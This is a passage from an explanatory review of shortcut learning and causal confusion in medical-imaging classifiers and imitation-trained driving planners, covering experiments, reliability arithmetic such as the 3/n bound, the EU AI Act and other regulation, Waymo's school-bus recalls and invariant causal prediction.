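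The researchers also edited films directly. In one example, they swapped the text markers that indicate left or right between a COVID-positive film and a COVID-negative one. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but they show that the model relied on text markers and shoulder position.

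Some cues were also present in data from a new hospital. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in either one. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a network that can recognise sex may not use it to detect COVID-19. Their evidence on positioning is stronger, since they showed that moving the shoulders changed the output.

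Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually audited hundreds of models, so the results did not depend on a single training run. It also reports that the choice of network mattered far less than the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also suggests that the data matter. In its tests, sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative films in COVIDx, a collection from the computer science community, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The tests looked only for particular cues, so those three collections could still contain others.

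Selection can also make a model appear to detect things that are not in the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. The networks predicted abstention from beans with what *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes as moderate accuracy, and produced corresponding heat maps. Hill and colleagues don't believe that beans leave a mark on the knee, but they don't attribute the result to chance either.

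A network could plausibly predict diet from an X-ray by recognising where and when the image was taken, since both diet and X-ray machines vary between regions. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues found that a network could recognise the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken (*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, 2024). Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year. A network that recognises the centre would predict any habit that differs between centres better than chance.

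The bean result matters because it is too implausible to believe. A reader would have had less reason to doubt the same network if it had predicted something medically reasonable, such as who would later need surgery. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that 97% trained models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% tested them on outside data. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, compared with 0.78 for models that predicted structural damage. The review notes that surgery also depends on things other than disease, including access to care. The surgery models therefore had more opportunity to use shortcuts, though this doesn't mean that they did.

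### Treatment already given

A radiologist found the chest drain shortcut by reviewing a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* examined a public network trained on the same NIH collection of 112,120 films. The radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain, then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

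The study did not edit drains out of the films, so the gap could have another explanation. Collapses without a drain may be smaller and harder to see. In the same paper, a hip-fracture network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are difficult to detect. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap here, because the model did better on films with a drain. A drain lets the lung expand again, which should make the collapse harder to see on those films.

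*Slicing Through Bias* provides further evidence, because its gap between men and women was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data from CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, for the presence of drains. The same problem can affect any comparison between groups of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* warns that an apparent gap may reflect differences in the mix of cases between groups, and its tests give every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels.

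Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on chest drains could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, and that it may generalise well to other hospitals but have little clinical use.

### Marks that people add

Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. The ink shows that a doctor was suspicious, so like the drain, it appears only after someone has partly made the diagnosis. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma-detection network trained on more than 120,000 close-up skin images. The researchers photographed 130 moles (107 benign and 23 melanomas) without ink, then marked the skin and photographed them again. They also cropped the ink out of the marked images.

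| Images | Melanomas found | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 3 | 0.993 |

This is one of the cleanest designs in the field, because the mole was the same in every version and the researchers added the ink themselves. The paper suggests that the network may have responded to ink because ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. The network did better on the cropped images than on the ones that never had ink. Cropping removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole larger in the frame, so the ink cannot have been the only thing outside the mole that affected the network.

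Printed marks can also act as shortcuts. Physician's Weekly summarises a test by Julia Winkler, Katharina Sies and colleagues, who added the scale bars that some skin cameras superimpose on their pictures. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but four of the bars lowered specificity to between 43.9% and 0%, at which the network flagged every benign mole.

### Which cues a person can see

Some of these cues are obvious to anyone who looks for them, while others are invisible even to a specialist.

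| Cue | Origin | Visible to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Token or text marker on an X-ray | Acquisition | Yes |
| Position of the shoulders | Acquisition | Yes |
| Hospital traces spread across the film | Acquisition | Mostly not |
| Field strength of an MRI scanner | Acquisition | No, according to Won and colleagues |
| Photoacoustic machine | Acquisition | Rings and streaks at first, little after correction |
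| Source of the diet predictions | Probably selection and acquisition | No |
| Chest drain | Treatment | Yes |
| Ink, scale bars and arrows | Annotation | Yes |

Reviewers can miss even visible cues. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable films with the colours inverted, so that air looked white, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only after going through images by hand. Radiologists read films for signs of disease and have no reason to study the lettering. Cues that aren't visible are harder to catch. To check for field strength, a reviewer would need the scanner's settings in the records, and for a cue like the one behind the diet predictions, it isn't clear which records to check.

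### Research models and products on the market

These findings don't measure how often products on the market fail. Researchers tend to study the cues they suspect, and it is easier to publish a finding that a model uses an absurd cue than a finding that it behaves well. Several of the most dramatic figures also come from correlations that the researchers created, as with the MRI scanners, the photoacoustic machines and the artificial pneumonia cohorts. The COVID-19 models were copies of published research designs, many of which were probably never fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason.

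Published cases can also understate how common shortcuts are, because a study that never looks for a shortcut won't report one. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. The true rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) add in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that most tools for evaluating and reducing such bias had been tried mainly outside medicine.

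Among these cases, only the melanoma network was approved for sale as a medical device in Europe when researchers tested it in 2018. It still raised false alarms on more than half of the benign moles with ink around them. Clinics could avoid this fault by photographing moles before marking them, but only if staff had been told to do so. The test covered one product and 130 moles, so it cannot show how many other approved devices have a similar fault.

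## Causal confusion in driving models trained by imitation

A driving model's actions change its later inputs. If it brakes, the car slows down, and the next camera frames and speed readings show the result. A network that analyzes photographs of moles has no such effect on its inputs, so a clinic can permanently remove ink marks from them by no longer inking moles before photographing them.

Many automated driving systems use an *end-to-end planner*, a network that turns camera input into a planned path for the car. Engineers usually train it by *imitation learning*. They record an expert, either a human or a program that drives well in a simulator, and adjust the network until its output matches what the expert did at each moment. X-ray classifiers are trained in the same way, but here the label is the expert's action. *Causal confusion* occurs when the trained model bases its output on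 a correlate or an effect of the expert's action instead of its cause.

### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use two hypothetical models to explain the problem. Model A's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B's input is the same except that the dashboard is masked. Both models fit the recorded driving well, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

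Some invented numbers show why training favours this rule. Suppose a recording has 6,000 frames, and the driver brakes in 1,200 of them, in 20 separate stretches. The light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it. That makes 40 errors, so the rule matches the driver 99.3% of the time, and it would do about as well on held-back frames. In the notation used earlier,

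P(brake | light on) = 1,180/1,200 = 0.98,

P(brake | do(light on)) = 1,200/6,000 = 0.20.

Rewiring the light so that it stayed on would not make the driver brake more often.

When the rule controls the car and a pedestrian steps out while the brake light is off, the car does not brake, so the light stays off. The rule got only a few frames of the recording wrong, but they included every moment when the driver began to brake for something on the road.

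The brake light correlates with the expert's next action because the two share a cause, not because the light makes the expert brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies this cause as the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake and so turns on the light. De Haan and colleagues instead treat the whole previous state and action as the confounder.

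The dashboard brake light resembles the chest drain on an X-ray, since both show that an expert has already acted. But the driving model's shortcut can fail as soon as the model takes over, because the light then shows the model's actions instead of the expert's. Unlike most diagnosis, driving is also a causal task, so a causally relevant feature is a cause of the label.

### Why more input can make a worse driver

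De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks without this information approached the expert's performance with more demonstrations. The others needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

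Wang and colleagues tested driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, with 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. Although the margins of error on the collision figures are wide, the model also covered almost 50% less distance than the other.

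Driving models trained by imitation use the previous action because it lowers the loss and is easy to extract, although an ideal learner could ignore this extra information. The same two properties led models to rely on shortcuts in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

Overfitting could explain such results, but Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found the same pattern without it. They trained simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. Models that received a history of past states fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. Park and Levine leave open whether the models were copying past actions or whether larger inputs are more likely to contain something unfamiliar. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes a similar dispute over whether to call such failures causal confusion or a distribution shift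 driven by feedback. The explanations can overlap, since a model that copies past actions will also steer into situations missing from the expert's demonstrations.

### Cars that stay stopped

Masking the dashboard removes the brake light, but other traces of the driver's recent actions are harder to remove. The car's speed is one of them, and a planner needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an *inertia problem* that results. In recordings, a car that is standing still, for example at a red light, nearly always stays still in the next frame. A model can learn from this not to accelerate at low speed, and then fail to start again after it stops.

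Codevilla and colleagues trained models on between 2 and 100 hours of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still without trying to move. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the best model was trained on only 10 hours. They attribute this to recordings that grow longer without becoming more varied. That may not be the whole explanation, because Park and Levine found a small drop in performance with more data even when both datasets came from exactly the same source.

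Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem, though some cars still did not start moving. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

A model can also work out past actions from the images alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The recorded actions are a long run of "brake" and then of "accelerate". A model that repeats the previous action, which it can infer from the last two frames, is wrong only at the switch from braking to accelerating, but a car driven this way never leaves the light.

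The experiments used six simulated robots instead of cars. A separate network learned to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine, and it predicted imitators more accurately than experts on all six tasks. For the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some robots never began to move.

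### Planning without the cameras

*Open-loop testing* compares a planner's path with the path in a recording. *Closed-loop testing* lets the planner drive, usually in a simulator, so that its actions change its later inputs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused models as having low open-loop loss but performing poorly in closed loop. A model that followed the invented brake-light rule would show the same pattern.

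Much of the open-loop work has used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reported that a small network with no camera or laser input had about 20% lower average path error than planners that used such sensors, although those planners did better on collisions. The small network received the car's past path, which arguably helped it too much. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the past path in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's *ego status* (its speed, acceleration and heading) and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, which also received ego status, and then altered VAD's inputs.

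| Planner | Average path error | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

Blanking every camera added only 9 centimetres to VAD's average error, while halving its speed input added almost 3 metres. The response to speed is not a fault in itself, because a slower car covers less ground in the next three seconds. The small response to blank images is more worrying. VAD did use its cameras for something, though, because collisions and road-edge crossings rose by half or more when the images were blank. The average error barely reflected this because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing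 as before is usually right.

Newer models can have a similar weakness. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) studies Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the model's planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the model's planned travel distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. However, most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so the low correlation with distance is weak evidence of a fault.

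Their closed-loop test gives stronger evidence. In 24 simulated scenes, the vehicle ahead stopped and Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with matched runs in which the other vehicle kept going, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes.

Leaving out ego status does not solve the problem either. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, which plans from video without the car's speed as an input. It collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 and left the road in most runs. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ego status.

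### What open-loop scores can show

An open-loop test places the planner only in situations that the expert reached, so it does not test how the planner handles the results of its own mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists other reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe path that differs from the recorded one, and they usually do not account for how other road users would react. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a path into steering. A planner can therefore do well in one test and badly in the other without being causally confused, although *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* attributes the drop to causal confusion.

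Open-loop results still give some indication of closed-loop performance if the data and the score are demanding enough. On the more varied driving in *DriveE2E* (2025), a planner that used only ego status had the largest path error and drove worst in closed loop. VAD had the smallest path error, but UniAD drove best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results and found that newer open-loop scores, which reward progress and penalise collisions and leaving the road, ranked planners in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests. The rank correlation was 0.90, but only eight planners had complete data. The paper also cites earlier findings that average path error does not reliably correlate with closed-loop driving performance.

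*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as the default closed-loop test for end-to-end planners. Each of its 220 simulated routes contains one difficult situation. A crash doesn't show which cue misled the planner, so researchers also remove individual road users from a scene and check whether the plan changes.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

The errors described so far arise even when the learner's input includes what the expert reacted to. In simulators, that information is often missing, because the expert is usually a program that reads the exact position and speed of every object, while the learner has only cameras and other sensors. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the learner receives an image with no visible reason to brake. It can predict the braking only from something that correlates with it, such as the van or the car's falling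 speed.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the expert acts on less privileged information. They changed an existing expert program to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the learner's view, drive more slowly in poor visibility, and leave more room where the learner could not judge speeds precisely. They then trained the same planner on the same amount of data from each version of the expert. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

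| Training data | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert matched to the learner's view | 34.1 | 84.9 |

The new expert drove about as well as the old one, so better driving by the expert does not explain the learner's improvement. Part of the gain may come from the new expert's extra caution, which would help any learner that makes mistakes. The scores also don't show which cues the planner used before and after the change.

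Nguyen and colleagues observed a shortcut more directly in how the planner followed its route. The planner receives a *target point*, a location further along the route, and it tended to steer straight for that point even when a vehicle was in the way. Feeding the point into the network earlier, where it could be combined with the view of the road, raised the Longest6 score to 40.7. Adding the previous and next points raised it to 42.1. However, deviations from the route became more common, because steering straight for the target point had also brought the car back when it drifted. A planner that loses this shortcut may need another way to recover.

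With more data and better sensors, their best planner scored 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6, compared with about 97 and 73 for the expert. They attribute most of the remaining gap to problems with imitation itself, such as errors that build up and the planner's inability to recover after leaving the route. It is still an open question whether human recordings cause the same mismatch.

### Whether closed-loop training removes the problem

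If the trouble starts when the model takes over from the expert, one remedy is to let the model drive during training. In a method called DAgger, the model drives, an expert states what they would have done in each situation, and those answers are added to the training data. This would correct the brake-light rule, because the model would drive toward pedestrians with the light off, the expert would answer "brake", and the light would no longer predict the right action. *Reinforcement learning* replaces the expert's answers with rewards for good driving and penalties for events such as crashes, which would also discourage the model from using the rule.

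There is good evidence that this helps. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger improved the confused models but needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Their own method, which tries different sets of input features and keeps those that work, needed far fewer. For driving, *RAD* (2025) names causal confusion as a reason to use reinforcement learning and trains a planner inside 3D reconstructions of driving scenes. The planner's collision rate was a third that of planners trained by imitation alone.

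A lower collision rate doesn't show that a planner relies on the right causes, though. RAD also keeps an imitation term in its training to make the car drive like a human, so the model is still partly trained to copy. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues found that success fell sharply in heavy traffic for every method they compared, including those that had practised driving during training. Current methods are much stronger, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as an ongoing hazard. It calls DAgger general but resource-intensive, and adds that no fix that needs fewer resources has been shown to work beyond the case it was built for.

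Closed-loop training works best against correlations that the model's own driving can break, such as those with the brake light, the car's speed or its previous action. It is much less effective against correlations built into the training environment. If every simulated pedestrian crosses at zebra stripes, a planner can drive millions of kilometres without being penalised for relying on the stripes.

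## What reliability is required and what evidence the rules ask for

A planner that drives a long way without killing anyone may still be more dangerous than a human driver, because road deaths are rare per mile. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet with twice that rate would have an 80% chance of completing its first 10 million miles without a death.

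### The 3/n bound

Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars. Setting 3/n equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives n = 275 million miles, which the cars must drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

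Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The relative margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

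The bound also assumes that future conditions resemble the test and that the car stays the same, but companies often update the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher defends the calculation as a best case. If the evidence would be too weak even under these assumptions, the claim based on it is certainly too optimistic.

The same researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although no company would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Engineers who start out 50% confident that it is the safer kind can be 74% confident after 50 million miles without a death. If they start at 90%, they reach 96%, but most of that confidence comes from earlier design work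 and other tests, and someone who doubts that work will doubt the conclusion too. The researcher accepts in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

### A rare missed diagnosis

The same arithmetic applies to a diagnostic model. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs. Only patients with a collapsed lung count as trials, so the model must detect 3,000 of them without a miss. If 1 film in 100 shows a collapse, the hospital needs about 300,000 films. It also needs very accurate labels, because an error rate above 1 in 1,000 among the collapsed lungs could hide real misses or create false ones.

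The number of films needed also depends on the mix of patients. In the NIH test set described earlier, 80% of collapsed lungs already had a chest drain. With that mix, the 3,000 cases would include only 600 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A perfect score on those 600 gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, which is five times the hospital's limit. Showing that the limit is met for them would take 15,000 collapsed lungs, or 1.5 million films.

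Published tests are usually much smaller. The melanoma network tested with surgical ink found all 23 melanomas in the inked images, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%. Indiana supplied only 39 films with pneumonia for the study by Zech and colleagues, so even a model that found every one could still have a miss rate of 7%.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also stricter than most doctors could meet. If a hospital accepts a miss rate of 10%, then 30 cases without a miss are enough. Medical developers have another advantage over car makers because they can test a model on old films with known outcomes without putting anyone at risk.

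### What robotaxi fleets have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 50 million miles without a human driver by December 2024, according to the website Live in the Future. Even if no one had died, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal since Kalra and Paddock wrote. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that an investigation of nearly 3,000 vehicles covers about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, which implies a total of roughly 3,900. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years, so it no longer needs decades to produce basic evidence about deaths. But the cars are already carrying passengers while that evidence accumulates, and the miles come from several versions of the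 software.

Evidence about less serious harm builds up faster because such harm is more common. Live in the Future cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo says its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is a twelfth of the human rate. Waymo was involved in both comparisons, but they are substantial evidence that its cars crash less often on the roads they use.

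A good average can hide a situation that the software handles badly. A recall notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. A second NHTSA notice describes cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a remedy.

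### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. These include the many AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

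Article 15 gives no maximum error rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail, but most of them don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Articles 13 and 14 come closer to addressing what a system bases its decisions on. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. People overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and must be made aware that they may tend to rely on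 it too much.

None of these three articles requires a decision to rest on causally relevant features, or a developer to test whether it does. The model that relied on the marker at the two invented hospitals might reach the accuracy its developer declared there. A developer who knew about the marker would have to warn users that accuracy would fall if the mix of patients changed, but one who had never looked for a shortcut could not give that warning. The word "foreseeable" arguably gives developers a reason to look.

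These duties don't apply yet because the *Digital Omnibus*, an amending law, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A device already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product law gives enough protection for some of the duties to be limited.

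Articles 13 to 15 of the Act don't apply directly to high-risk systems in cars, because the Act puts vehicle approval laws in a separate group of product laws. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws in that group to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

### Device guidance and driving standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing a model on data that are independent of its training data and represent its intended patients, and reporting results for subgroups of patients. This is mainly evidence of performance. The draft also recommends describing the model and its limitations, but such a description need not establish which image features produced a given result. FDA guidance is advisory, whether draft or final.

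UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Authorities test the car and review the manufacturer's safety documents. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving add a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also call for monitoring cars on the road. The evidence covers how the manufacturer manages risk as well as test scores, but the safety requirements are still about what the car does.

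UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to make a safety case that justifies the claim that the product is safe and responds to likely objections. It sets no minimum performance level. Evidence of which cues a pedestrian detector uses would fit well in a safety case, but the standard does not prescribe a causal test of each decision, so a developer could also argue from other evidence.

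ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, as when a working camera system misinterprets a scene. Developers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour, including unknown ones. A pedestrian far from any zebra crossing could be a triggering condition for a detector that relies on the stripes. This search requires more than a test score, but a developer can find the condition by observing where the detector fails, without establishing that the missing stripes are the reason.

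ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this kind of safety work to AI in road vehicles. It covers the training data as well as the finished model, and calls for an argument that the AI meets its safety requirements. Developers can therefore use it to report shortcuts in their data, but it too does not require a causal explanation for every decision.

### Waymo and the school buses

The United States has no federal approval step for a car's driving software, so regulators usually examine faults after they appear on the road. For example, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had violated the rule on stopping for school buses. The rule requires drivers to stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to stay stopped while children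 get on or off.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. The feature existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour, so no number of miles with the older software could have revealed the problem.

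Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November. The Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

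On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the fix and determine what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

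The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If 10 incidents came in the first period and 11 in the second, the monthly rate fell by about 80%. The real counts could also show a much smaller improvement, or none.

The public record does not show that a shortcut caused any of these incidents. In the fault that Waymo describes, the car had already stopped or slowed down for the bus, and the error came when it judged that it was blocking another vehicle. A misleading cue in the prediction software could have contributed to that judgment, but the recall report doesn't identify one. In the January incident, the car moved after the remote worker gave a wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable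 cause.

Better performance data could show whether the fix works without showing why the cars failed. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all using the current software.

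## The argument from reliability to causal features

Even 3,000 encounters with school buses and no violation would be weak evidence about a city with different streets, or about Waymo's next software release. Since nobody can test everything in advance, researchers look for a reason to expect that a model will keep working under new conditions. The usual reason is causal. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

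1. No affordable test covers all the conditions in which a safety-critical model will have to work.
2. Some of those conditions will differ from the ones in which its developers trained and tested it.
3. A model that relies on shortcuts will fail under some of these differences.
4. The mechanisms that tie causally relevant features to the target stay the same under these differences.
5. So a reliable model has to base its decisions on causally relevant features.

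Few people would dispute that tests are incomplete and that conditions change. The 3/n bound implies that most developers cannot run enough tests to get direct evidence about rare failures, and in the study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia labels were almost thirty times as common at one hospital system as at another. But operators can limit how much conditions change. A clinic can photograph moles before inking them, and Waymo can keep its cars off roads that flood. Such measures make a model more reliable without changing the features it uses, though they work only against differences that someone has thought of.

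Most of the disagreement is about whether causal mechanisms really are stable, and whether that makes causally relevant features necessary.

### The best predictor in the worst case

The claim about stable mechanisms has an exact version. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target Y and a set of inputs measured in several environments, such as hospitals. The environments may differ through interventions on any variable except Y, and nobody needs to know what the interventions were. If the inputs include all the direct causes of Y, then

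P(Y | direct causes of Y)

is the same in every environment. A set of inputs with this property is *invariant*. The property can fail if even one direct cause is missing from the set.

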